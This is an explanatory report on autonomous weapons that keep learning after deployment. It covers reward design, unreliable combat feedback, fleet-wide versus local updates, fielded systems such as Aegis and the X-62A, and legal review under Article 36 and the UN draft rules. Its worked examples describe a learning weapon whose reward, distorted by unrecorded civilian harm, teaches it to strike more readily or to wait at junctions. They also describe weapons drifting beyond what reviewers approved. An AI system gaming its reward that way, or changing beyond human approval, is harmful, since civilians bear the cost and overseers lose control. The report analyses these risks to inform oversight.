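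An **autonomous weapon** is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Existing examples include mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Militaries typically use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can step in.

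Learning is separate from autonomy. A mine is autonomous but does not learn. A missile that learned to fly better in strong wind would still not be autonomous in this sense if a person picked every target.

### Tanks covered in tyres

In May 2025, lawyers and engineers at a symposium on the future of warfare discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks. The other side's sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military targets, and its forces have to update the software. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* argues that armed forces need to make such updates quickly, sometimes in hours rather than weeks or months. It cites Ukraine, where each side soon counters the other's innovations.

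Officials describe the same pressure. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in March 2026 that his country must outperform Russia "in every technological cycle" (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026, *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*). A month earlier, the US Navy secretary, John Phelan, called obsolescence "nearly immediate", according to Janes.

How fast an update has to be depends on how often the enemy changes. Suppose the enemy introduces a new disguise every 14 days, and each one works until the other side updates its recognition software. If an update takes ten days, the software works on 4 days out of 14, or 29% of the time. If it takes one day, that rises to 93%, and if it takes six hours, to 98%. Most of the gain comes from cutting ten days to one, which still leaves time for a test, so the tyre scenario is a good reason to update quickly but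 not to skip the test.

Jamming can change much faster than a disguise. Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* reports that Karen Haigh, an author on electronic warfare, has said unfamiliar emitters (sources of radio or radar signals) can be lethal in less than a minute. Nobody can collect data, train a new version and test it in that time. A weapon whose fixed policy can't cope with such a signal will lose unless it can learn on the spot.

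### What learning would change, function by function

*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) recommends looking at the functions that autonomy performs in a weapon rather than at the weapon as a whole. This approach is also useful for learning, because designers can let one function learn and freeze the others.

In **navigation**, a weapon could learn to correct for wind, a damaged propeller or a worn motor, as in the case of the robot arm with worn joints. SIPRI notes that navigation is easier to automate in the air and under water than on land, where there are more obstacles, and people and vehicles behave unpredictably. The reward could be based on how closely the weapon follows its planned path, measured many times a minute, but this requires accurate position data. If an enemy transmits false satellite signals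 that shift a drone's apparent position by 200 metres, the drone will score correct movements as errors and learn to make wrong ones, which could cause it to crash or deliver a weapon to the wrong street.

To **resist jamming**, a radio would learn when to transmit, on which channel and at what power. The Tribune's *DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled 'smart' radios* describes radios that look for unused channels and switch between them, potentially within microseconds. A radio can do this with a fixed rule, but one that learns would also estimate which channels work best against the jammer it faces.

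The reward could be the share of messages that arrive, which would give the weapon frequent feedback. The walking app needed about seven trials to register a sharp drop in its success rate, and a radio that sends 100 messages a second completes seven trials in less than a tenth of a second. A wrong choice usually loses only a few messages, but if the link also carries the operator's order to stop an attack, people can die if that order is lost. If the reward counted only the weapon's own messages, the weapon would also learn to favour a channel that an ambulance service is using, as long as its messages got through.

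A jammer aimed at the enemy gets poorer feedback because it can't directly observe whether the enemy's radar has lost its target. It has to infer this from the enemy's behavior, which the enemy can fake.

**Tracking** means following an object after a person or another part of the weapon has picked it out. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, a formula that combines each new measurement with a prediction of where the object should be. Haigh counts this as machine learning, but in a basic Kalman filter only the estimate of the object's position and speed changes, much as AlphaGo revised its search tree during a game without changing its weights. A tracker that learned in operation would also change how it predicts movement, or how much it relies on each sensor.

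Each new measurement shows how accurate the last prediction was, so a tracker gets a score several times a second without human help. However, the score only measures how accurately the tracker is following an object, which may not be the intended target. If a tank and a bus cross paths and the tracker switches from the tank to the bus, its predictions may remain excellent, and the updates will reinforce whatever led to the switch.

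**Recognising targets** has no such built-in score. The weapon's own sensors produced the classification, so they can't reliably show that it was wrong. Someone has to examine the images or the wreckage and supply the right answer.

In the tyre scenario, a weapon could learn little by itself. When it fails to recognise a disguised tank, it does nothing and so gets no feedback. To discover its mistake through trial and error, it would have to attack objects that it does not classify as military, which the law forbids. People would have to find and label the missed tanks, which would be supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning.

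Even correct labels can lead to new errors. Suppose an update teaches the software to recognise 90% of tanks with tyres on them, but also makes it classify 5% of lorries loaded with tyres as tanks. In an area with 20 such tanks and 200 such lorries, it will flag 18 tanks and 10 lorries, so more than a third of the flagged vehicles are civilian. If the enemy then withdraws its tanks, the same software will flag 10 lorries and no tanks.

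**Deciding to engage** is the hardest function to score, and an error can kill people, which no later update can correct. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. SIPRI calls it debatable whether anyone could, or should, express these principles in terms a computer can reason with. A reward would have to do so, because the learning rule requires one number for each outcome. The ICRC adds that the status of a person or object can change with the circumstances. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and a school may become one while troops fire from it.

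Feedback is thus fastest and clearest in the functions least involved in choosing a target. A sensible compromise is to let the radio learn and keep the target recogniser frozen, but changes in one function can affect how well another works. Suppose a drone learns to approach at a low angle because it gets shot down less often that way. Its recogniser was tested on pictures taken from above, but now has to identify vehicles from the side. The recogniser's parameters have not changed, but its test results no longer show how well it works. Testers would have to limit the angles from which the weapon may attack, or test the recogniser for every angle the navigation software could learn.

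### Why feedback from combat is unreliable

A programmer accepts or rejects Composer's edit within an hour. In the Red Sea, where US warships shot down missiles and drones launched from Yemen, a ship took about 48 hours after an engagement to send off its material, according to officials quoted in Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks*. A ship that shoots at a missile over open water also has unusually good conditions for seeing the result. On land, smoke, darkness or enemy fire can hide it, and a destroyed decoy may look like a destroyed tank. A munition that explodes on impact can't observe the result, so other weapons can learn from the attack only through records made by others.

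Civilian harm is especially likely to go unrecorded. The attacker may never visit the site, and survivors may have no safe way to report what happened. If a report arrives, it may come months later, after thousands of updates. Someone would then need to find out which version carried out the attack and whether the current version still behaves the same way.

Combat also can't be repeated under controlled conditions, whereas a robot in a laboratory can try to stack the same ring 50 times. According to ASDNews' *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), self-driving car companies could draw on tens of millions of autonomous miles on roads with known rules. DARPA, the US military's research agency, considered it impractical to collect anything similar for military vehicles in hostile terrain, let alone for aircraft and ships, so it started a programme on systems that adapt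 to new conditions without a large new data set. But an agent that adapts after only a few outcomes also reacts strongly to flukes.

Finally, the enemy chooses much of what a weapon encounters. The ICRC points out that hacking, false signals and deception make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. A decoy can make any weapon waste a shot, but if the weapon learns, the decoy can also change how it treats later objects, much as deliberately poisoned training data does to other learning systems.

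### A hundred strikes and their rewards

An example shows how missing reports affect an agent's training. Suppose a weapon learns by policy gradients whether to strike or hold when it sees a vehicle it can't classify with confidence. Of these vehicles, 60% are military and 40% civilian. The designers set the reward at +1 for striking a military vehicle, −10 for striking a civilian one and 0 for holding. (The 10 is arbitrary, because the law sets no ratio for weighing civilian harm against military gain.) Observers confirm half of the strikes on military vehicles, but the records include only 5% of the strikes on civilian vehicles. All other strikes score 0.

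| Result of the strike | Strikes out of 100 | Reward with complete records | Reward the weapon receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicle, confirmed | 30 | +30 | +30 |
| Military vehicle, not confirmed | 30 | +30 | 0 |
| Civilian vehicle, recorded | 2 | −20 | −20 |
| Civilian vehicle, not recorded | 38 | −380 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **−340** | **+10** |

With complete records, the average reward for a strike would be −3.4, and the weapon would quickly learn to hold. The average in the actual records is +0.1, which is more than the reward for holding. If the baseline is 0, 30 of the 100 strikes raise the probability of striking, two lower it by about ten times as much each, and 68 leave it unchanged. On balance, the updates make the weapon strike more often, and its measured performance improves as it does so.

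The missing reports also change how certain the weapon has to be. If a vehicle has a probability q of being military, the average reward for a strike is

complete records: q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

actual records: 0.5q − 0.05 × 10(1 − q) = q − 0.5

The first is positive only if q is above 91%, and the second is positive whenever q is above 50%. The designers chose a penalty that should have made the weapon very cautious, but the gaps in the records let it favor striking at just over even odds. If reports of civilian harm never affected the reward, every strike with any chance of a confirmed hit would have a higher expected reward than holding fire.

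The records could also contain false successes. Suppose the camera that mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one also reports whether the weapon destroyed its target. If half of the 38 unrecorded civilian strikes count as confirmed hits, the total rises from +10 to +29.

The designers could try to compensate by doubling the reward for each confirmed hit and multiplying the penalty for each recorded civilian strike by 20. This restores the 91% threshold if the estimated reporting rates are exactly right. But if only 1% of civilian strikes are recorded, rather than 5%, the threshold falls to 67%. The designers would need to know how much harm goes unreported, which is very hard to find out in a war. The reporting rate probably also differs from one town to the next and falls where the fighting is worst.

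All of this can happen without an attacker, a bug or a badly chosen penalty. A weapon that does not learn in the field can make the same mistakes, but missing reports would not make it more willing to strike.

### One fleet or a thousand different weapons

Forces can collect records from all their weapons, train one new version and send it to everyone, or each weapon could learn only from what happens to it. Major Christopher Clark, who leads AI work in the US Marine Corps, describes something like the first approach in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy's Future Fleet Hinges on Autonomy, Agility*. Once the Marines have enough new images, they can retrain an image-recognition model and share it, in some cases with the whole organisation.

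Weapons that learn separately will come to behave differently even if they all face the same conditions. Suppose 1,000 drones each try an evasive manoeuvre 20 times, and each attempt has a 50% chance of working. By chance, it will work at most 7 times or at least 13 times for about a quarter of the drones. Some drones will come to rely on the manoeuvre and others will drop it. A centre that pooled all 20,000 attempts would estimate the success rate to within about one percentage point.

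Separate learning also multiplies the testing required. If one version needs 3,000 clean runs, 1,000 different versions need 3 million, and the next update makes those results outdated. A commander couldn't rely on experience with one drone to predict what another will do. Groups would be even harder to predict, because each drone would have to work with neighbours whose behaviour had changed in different ways.

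There are also arguments for letting each weapon learn in the field. Central updates need a working link, which an enemy can jam just when conditions change. A central version also reflects average conditions, so it may suit a unit in a forest badly if most of the data come from open fields. A bad central update reaches every weapon at once, whereas a bad lesson learned by one drone stays in that drone. Having many versions may also make it harder for the enemy to find one trick that works against all of them.

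Central learning still looks clearly better for recognising targets. Its main weaknesses have fairly simple remedies, such as testing separate versions for forests and fields and releasing updates in stages. Local learning is easier to justify for radio settings, where a unit must adapt within seconds and has many results to learn from. A force could also reset each unit to the tested version after every mission and send the unit's records to the centre. This would limit how far the unit could drift from the tested version, but it would have to relearn local conditions each time.

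### What armed forces have now

#### Learned pilots that change between flights

The best-documented tests of learned agents in a combat aircraft used the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. In December 2022, the agents completed 12 test flights, including dogfights and longer-range combat against simulated opponents. Engineers could switch between algorithms in minutes. One team updated its agents with flight data and flew the new versions within hours, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*.

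In 2023, the aircraft flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. Their role was similar to that of a backup controller for a learning agent.

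*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft in these tests did not yet use real-world sensors or face enemy interference or uncooperative opponents. The sensor gap has since narrowed. In Air Force tests in April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to intercept a real jet 27 times over eight flights (Lockheed Martin, *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*, 2026). In a parallel series of tests, engineers tried stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users (EIN Presswire, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

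On the X-62A, a well-equipped team could revise a learned agent and fly it again on the same day. The published accounts describe updates made between flights, so this is not an example of an agent that revises itself in the air.

#### Electronic warfare

Learning during a mission has been a goal in electronic warfare for many years. In 2010, DARPA began its BLADE project to use machine learning against enemy radio networks that adapt to jamming, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare*. In JED's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of EW* (2026), Haigh explains that specialists call a system "cognitive" if it goes beyond a static model and learns continuously from its own actions. Haigh's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* (June 2026) still presented learning "at mission-relevant timescales" as part of a vision.

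"Cognitive" can also mean something less ambitious. Colonel Larry Fenner, then commander of the US Air Force wing for electronic warfare, used it for AI that processes signals recorded on a mission so that people can engineer countermeasures. He said even this AI was not ready. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his remarks, which probably date from 2024, in *Air Force Electronic Warfare Chief Sees Limits to AI*.

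The systems closest to combat rely on people for updates. US engineers built the Angry Kitten jamming pod to imitate enemy jammers in training and are now preparing it for use against real air defences. When an enemy changes its radar tactics, government programmers can change the pod's response in days instead of months, according to DVIDS's *NAWCWD engineers turned a threat simulator into an offensive electronic attack weapon* (2026). The libraries that help aircraft identify threats go through validation and verification before use, according to Air University's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force's EMSO wing*.

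In July 2026, L3Harris (2026) announced a test flight in which drones detected, analysed and responded to electromagnetic threats without human intervention. The drones acted autonomously, but the announcement is not evidence that they learned from the result, because a frozen policy can also respond to a threat.

#### Ships and helicopters

Aegis, the combat system that US warships use to detect threats and direct their defences, is the closest thing to a fielded weapon that learns, but it learns indirectly. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026) describes a system that "learns from every mission". The Navy downloads mission data and sends them to the company, where specialists use AI to analyse them and update the "weights" files that refine the system. These files help the radar tell real threats from other objects. Automated tests have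 helped to cut the cycle from months to days or even hours.

This is close to the gated arrangement, with specialists involved. It grew out of faster human analysis during the Red Sea fighting. A central team studied every shootdown and developed software updates for the destroyers (Navy Times, *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*, 2024). The Navy used this feedback loop 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days, and shortened the cycle further during the war with Iran in 2026. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson credited automated testing with quickly showing whether an update was ready for a ship at sea (Taylor, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*, 2026).

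A sonar system called SensorMAX is faster still. According to Lockheed Martin (2026), operators on the ground in an exercise off Hawaii in summer 2026 labelled a new underwater sound, retrained the classifier in under five minutes and sent the update to helicopters in flight. The company lists the steps as capture, label, retrain and deploy, and doesn't mention a test. If there is none, one wrong label could mislead every crew that receives the update. The system assists the crew and does not attack, so people still have a chance to catch the error.

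The Navy is also installing kits on ships to collect data for improving AI systems. Phelan said the kits turn ships into "learning systems, not static platforms", but DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026) calls the effort nascent and reports the delivery of only the first kit.

#### Ukraine's archive of combat footage

Ukraine probably has the largest collection of data for this purpose. In March 2026, it opened its battlefield data to allies that want to train AI for drones (Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). According to DW, the archive holds more than two million hours of combat drone footage and grows by over five terabytes every day. People have annotated millions of frames, and neural networks trained on them already detect ground and air targets in Delta, Ukraine's battle management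 network (Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*).

The training takes place away from the front. Developers send their training and validation code to a secure platform and can't copy the footage, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. This central learning from real combat deals with part of the feedback problem, because people can label a vehicle that every drone missed. The archive is less help with harm that no camera recorded, which may include harm to people inside a building.

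#### Is there a weapon that retrains itself?

No fielded weapon is publicly known to change its own targeting parameters during use. Such a weapon could exist, because armed forces keep much of this work secret, but the public evidence suggests that people and computers away from the weapon prepare its updates.

That is still a large change from 2017, when SIPRI wrote that machine learning in weapons was limited to experimental research and unlikely to enter deployed systems in the near future. SIPRI also warned that a system whose learning algorithm is not frozen might learn something nobody intended. The Navy and Lockheed Martin now plan to move Aegis data processing onto the ships, with a kit that could bring learning to "almost realtime". Lockheed Martin has not said whether a person would still approve each new set of weights.

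## Legal review and proposed rules for weapons that learn

If a ship can produce new weights for its combat system almost in real time, its navy has to decide whether a lawyer must approve each set before the crew uses it. International law requires many states to review new weapons, but the rule dates from 1977, when weapons changed only when people modified them.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this check a **legal review**. If the weapon would be unlawful in all circumstances, the state must not use it. If it would be unlawful only in some, the reviewers attach conditions to its use.

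Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does far worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Reviewers can turn these results into a checklist for commanders, who know the ground and the weather on the day.

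More than 170 states are parties to the protocol and have this duty by treaty. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both review their weapons. The US does so as a matter of policy and has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, so many parties probably neglect their duty. Those that comply usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can't check whether any review has dealt with learning.

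Buchan argues that every state has a narrower duty to review weapons before fielding them. The Geneva Conventions and customary law oblige states "to respect and to ensure respect" for international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and in Buchan's view a state can't do this without such reviews. The duty doesn't cover the early stages of research, or other branches of law such as human rights. But it might fit a weapon that changes after its adoption better than the broader duty does, because it concerns what armed forces use and not how they acquire it.

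A legal review covers the part of a weapon that explodes and the other components critical to an attack. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, count a missile's targeting sensor as part of the missile. By that standard, learned navigation should also be reviewed if it affects how well a weapon recognises targets, as it did for the drone that learned to approach at a low angle.

All this assumes that the weapon will behave in use as it did in the tests. That is a safe assumption for a rifle, which will fire the same way next year. The soldier who carries the rifle also decides whether a person is a lawful target, so reviewers don't have to examine that decision. They do have to examine it when a weapon selects its own targets, and learning can change how the weapon selects them. Buchan warns that a good test record may be luck if nobody can explain how a system achieved it. If the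 system has kept learning since the tests, the record also comes from an earlier version.

### Reviewing what a weapon has yet to learn

A single review before deployment could deal with learning only if reviewers anticipated everything the weapon might encounter, how each encounter would change its behaviour, and whether each change would be lawful. Reviewers may be able to do this for a radio that learns to choose among 20 channels, but almost certainly not for a weapon that learns whom to attack while an enemy tries to mislead it.

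Many specialists therefore favour repeated reviews during the weapon's service. In one version, a state would certify the weapon for a limited set of situations, monitor it in use and re-examine it when its behaviour changed. But Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield, and under this approach armed forces may use a weapon that has learned new behaviour before a lawyer has examined the change.

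To solve this problem, legal scholars who study learning in operation, which they call *in situ* learning, have proposed that each review cover the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review. The reviewers must be sufficiently certain that its behaviour won't go beyond that in the meantime. If they are right each time, the reviews leave no gap.

Suppose a weapon may not fire at anything within 200 metres of civilians. At the time of the review it keeps a distance of 300 metres, and its designers have capped the change in this distance at 2 metres per engagement. The weapon could reach the 200-metre limit after (300 − 200)/2 = 50 engagements. At ten engagements a day, the next review must take place within five days. If the designers lower the cap to half a metre, the reviewers have 20 days.

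Few learned behaviours can be reduced to a single number like this, and limiting the size of a network's updates does not limit how much its behaviour changes. Designers would do better to build the 200-metre limit into a shield that blocks any closer shot, whatever the weapon has learned. Reviewers could then concentrate on the shield and the sensors that must detect the civilians, as long as both stay the same.

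The condition is also hard to meet in practice. A loitering munition that explodes on its target can't be reviewed again, so if it learns during its only flight, the first review has to cover everything it might learn. If 1,000 drones learn separately, each may need its own review, and a qualified reviewer has to get to them between missions. Researchers are working on weapons that would report their own changes, which could at least show when a new review might be necessary.

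A gated weapon avoids much of this trouble. Because no update can enter use before its review, reviewers can examine the updated version instead of predicting what the weapon will learn next, but they have to repeat the review for every update.

### The "locate and shoot" test

It would be unreasonable to require a legal review of every learned improvement. The same scholars would not require a new review when a weapon gets better at a fixed goal, provided that the improvement does not raise the risk of unlawful behaviour. Their example is a weapon with the task "locate and shoot" that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target.

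Suppose a vehicle moves at 15 metres a second and a projectile takes two seconds to reach it. A shot at the vehicle's current position lands 30 metres behind it. A weapon that learns to aim 30 metres ahead hits more often and needs fewer shots. Some of the risk moves from people behind the vehicle to people in front of it, because the driver may brake after the weapon fires. But the overall danger to bystanders probably falls, and a new review would achieve little.

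Much worse, the same reward could teach the weapon to attack vehicles at junctions, where they slow down and are easier to hit.

| | Open road | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit | 50% | 90% |
| Average shots per vehicle destroyed | 2 | 1.1 |
| Civilians near each shot, on average | 0.1 | 2 |
| Civilians exposed per vehicle destroyed | 0.2 | 2.2 |

With these invented figures, a weapon that learns to wait for vehicles at junctions puts civilians in eleven times as much danger for each vehicle it destroys. Its goal has not changed, and it still finds and shoots the same kind of target, but more efficiently.

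The scholars' distinction gives the right answer in both cases. Learning to aim ahead needs no new review, but learning to wait at junctions does, because it increases the risk to civilians and so reopens the question of whether the state is taking all feasible precautions. They similarly say that designers might stop the weapon from learning to engage targets closer to civilians than the first review considered, even if doing so would let it hit more targets.

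Finding out which side a particular change falls on is much harder. In the weapon's own records, both changes appear as more hits with fewer shots. Telling them apart requires knowing how many civilians were nearby, and information about civilian harm is the part of the record most likely to be missing. A state may therefore have to do much of the work of a review before it can establish that it doesn't need one.

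Some changes also lower one risk and raise another. Suppose a weapon mistakes 4% of buses and 0.5% of ambulances for military vehicles, and an update changes both rates to 1%. In an area with 1,000 buses and 50 ambulances, the expected number of mistakes falls from about 40 to 10.5. But the risk to each ambulance doubles, and the law gives ambulances special protection. An average would show only the improvement, so the rule that legal risk must not rise has to apply to each protected group separately.

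### When does a changed weapon become a new one?

Buchan argues that states need not review AI weapons continuously, because Article 36 covers "new" weapons and an existing weapon becomes new only when it undergoes a material change. Australia's official guide goes further by extending the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service.

Under Buchan's test, for example, software that passively defends a state's own computer networks needs a new review if somebody modifies it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel does not require one.

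These answers are sensible, but both examples involve changes that people plan. An engineer who gives defensive software the ability to attack can consult a lawyer first. When a weapon learns to wait at junctions, nobody has decided to make the change, so there is no obvious point at which to ask whether it is material. A state that adopts Buchan's test therefore still has to monitor a learning weapon continuously. Engineers can do this and call in lawyers when the weapon's measured behaviour leaves the range that the original review covered.

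Australia's approach and Buchan's both require somebody to keep monitoring the weapon, and differ mainly over how often a lawyer has to form a new opinion. Continuous monitoring without a fixed review schedule detects only what the engineers thought to measure. A regular review gives somebody a reason to look for other changes.

### American rules and faster reviews

The United States has detailed rules for reviewing weapons, although Article 36 doesn't bind it. Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough describe these rules in an article for the Lieber Institute. The Department of Defense requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Lawyers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering and whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. They then consider how the armed forces intend to use the weapon and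 whether it needs special restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

Under Army rules, a legal opinion is no longer valid if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. The condition about effects could be useful for weapons that learn, because a weapon that learns to wait at junctions has different effects even though its intended use is the same. It is less clear whether the rule would apply, since no soldier modified the weapon.

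Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, a system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The tests should show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. For legal reviews, the directive refers back to the department's general rules on acquiring and modifying weapons. A learned change could therefore lead to a new test but no new legal opinion. The directive is also a weaker safeguard than a treaty because the department can revise it on its own.

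McKee and Colclough think the present system of legal review is too slow for a war like the one in Ukraine. One division of the Army's legal service normally reviews all the Army's weapons, which they call a single point of failure. If every round of the Navy's feedback loop for Aegis had required a full review, Aegis would have needed a new legal opinion about every eight days.

They propose three remedies:

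- Lawyers attached to a unit would carry out a preliminary review, and final approval would move up the legal chain as the weapon matured. In wartime, lower levels could receive more authority.
- Commanders and lawyers responsible for a whole theatre of war would handle certain categories of review. The central office might review the basic system, for example, and leave later modifications to them.
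- A board at the central office would set priorities and speed up urgent cases, with AI-enabled screening to sort them.

The second looks most promising for weapons that receive frequent updates. It resembles the way regulators approve changes to medical devices in advance. The central office could approve a target recogniser together with a range of permitted updates and the tests they must pass, and lawyers in the theatre would check that each update stayed within that range. For the tanks covered in tyres, this might take a day instead of weeks.

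Buchan cautions that a commander's legal adviser, who can review a weapon under Article 36, may not understand a complex AI system or have access to anyone who does. Delegating the decision therefore saves time only if the engineers and test results are also available in the theatre, because an adviser who can't interpret the tests can't properly review the weapon.

McKee and Colclough ask when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics should require a new legal review. They leave the question open but suggest that the Army define this more strictly. Their proposals also assume that people prepare each update and can show it to a lawyer before anyone uses it. An ungated weapon would have to stop after each engagement so that a lawyer could review its update, which would make it a gated weapon.

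### Objections to learning after activation

The ICRC argues that if a weapon's functioning changes after activation, its users may find it impossible to predict or limit the effects. Faster reviews would not help, because a commander has to judge an attack before launching it, and the weapon could change between that judgment and the moment it fires.

In a working paper for the final session of the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) also called for banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. These rules would reduce the harm a learning weapon could do, but they would still let it learn how to attack a tank in a crowded street.

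China has objected specifically to weapons that evolve. Its 2018 position paper for the UN talks listed evolution as one of five characteristics of fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning that a device learns by interacting with its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations. The paper treats the five characteristics as a set, and another is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so a learning weapon with a working off switch would fall outside the description, however far it evolved.

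The United States and Russia are among the states that oppose a new binding treaty because they consider existing law sufficient. There is a good argument for this view, since humanitarian law applies to every weapon, whatever its technology. An attack that would be unlawful if a soldier planned it is still unlawful if a weapon learned to carry it out, so the weapon at the junction raises a problem under the present rules.

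However, Article 36 does not define "new", set an interval between reviews or fix a standard of reliability for a machine. Two states could review the same learning weapon in good faith, and one might demand a new review every week while the other saw no need for a second one. The case for a specific rule on learning rests mainly on this uncertainty, and less on any legal gap that would permit indiscriminate weapons.

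### A clause on machine learning

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding its legal form. The convention has 128 parties, and the group could adopt a text only by consensus.

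The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) recommended that states ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This comes close to describing the ungated arrangement, but how much it would restrict depends on what "mission parameters" and "significantly" mean.

#### Mission parameters

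The draft does not define "parameters", but in this clause the word most naturally means the limits that people set for a weapon's mission, not the parameters of a neural network. Another clause in the same list mentions limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A weapon could change every weight in its network without changing any of these limits.

| What the weapon learns | Does a mission parameter change? | Does the danger to civilians rise? |
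|---|---|---|
| To aim further ahead of a moving vehicle | No | Probably not |
| To wait for vehicles at junctions | No | Yes |
| To fire when it is 70% certain of a target instead of 90% | Only if the required certainty counts as one | Yes |
| To search outside its assigned area | Yes | Probably |

On this reading, the clause prevents a weapon from rewriting its orders but lets it learn new ways to carry them out, so it would allow the behaviour at junctions. A broader reading would treat any setting that affects an attack as a mission parameter. The clause would then cover the behaviour at junctions, but it might also require human approval every time a weapon corrected for wind.

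Two other parts of the December draft would do more to address the junction. One recommended reviewing any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The other prohibited using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Both concern what a weapon does, so they would apply even if its mission parameters stayed the same. The prohibition comes closest to the ICRC's objection.

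#### How much change is significant?

The draft gave no threshold for "significantly" and did not say what the weapon should be compared with. Suppose a weapon extends its search radius by 1% a day. No single day's change looks significant, but after 70 days the radius has doubled and the area has quadrupled. The clause would prevent this only if states compared the weapon with the version people had approved, not the previous day's version.

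Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the word was raising concerns as early as January. By the final session the draft used "substantially", which was no clearer. In a debate on 1 September, according to a United Nations transcript (2026), India asked how to tell a substantial modification from one that was not. New Zealand preferred "materially", so that the clause would cover small changes with a real effect. The next day, Mexico shared Belgium's concerns about "substantial" (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026).

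On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a new draft that used "material" throughout. He explained that terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous (transcript, United Nations, 2026). The new word was probably an improvement, because "substantial" suggests a large change, whereas "material" suggests one that makes a difference, however small. Buchan also uses the word to decide when a weapon becomes new, and the draft shares the weakness of Buchan's test, since somebody still has to notice the change.

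#### Who has to approve a change, and when

States disagreed just as much about the human role. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Italy supported the clause because it would limit AI systems that learn after activation and could alter parameters entered by people. The chair had removed a phrase that confined the clause to weapons "active in an operational context". Germany agreed with the deletion and thought a person should carry out or authorise any substantial modification, whenever it occurs.

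Türkiye wanted the phrase restored, arguing that a weapon must still be able to defend itself, navigate and complete its mission when an enemy jams its communications. As an alternative, it suggested that a person could authorise either the modification or the later use of the modified system.

The effect of the alternative depends on when approval is given. If a person must approve each new version after the weapon changes itself and before that version is used, the clause is a fairly good safeguard, but a weapon whose communications are jammed can't get that approval. If a commander could authorise all future versions before the mission began, the clause would restrict very little.

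The United States doubted that the measure was always necessary to comply with the rules on attacks. It preferred a longer list of measures that states could choose from, since their legal obligations differ. South Africa supported human responsibility for significant changes but wanted enough flexibility for fast-moving battlefields.

A wider dispute over human control is also relevant to weapons that learn. Ireland proposed that people must still be able to act on their judgment while a weapon operates, because it was concerned that a decision made before activation means less the longer the weapon runs on its own. Czechia later argued that people can exercise judgment well before an attack, for instance during legal review, testing and the setting of limits. Germany liked most of Ireland's proposal but feared that it might imply constant supervision, which the law doesn't require.

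Ireland's concern is stronger for a learning weapon, because an ungated one changes after the human decision, while with a fixed weapon only the situation does. Czechia's view also makes the legal review more important, because if people exercise much of their control there, the review has to stay accurate for as long as the weapon is in use.

### The text that states adopted

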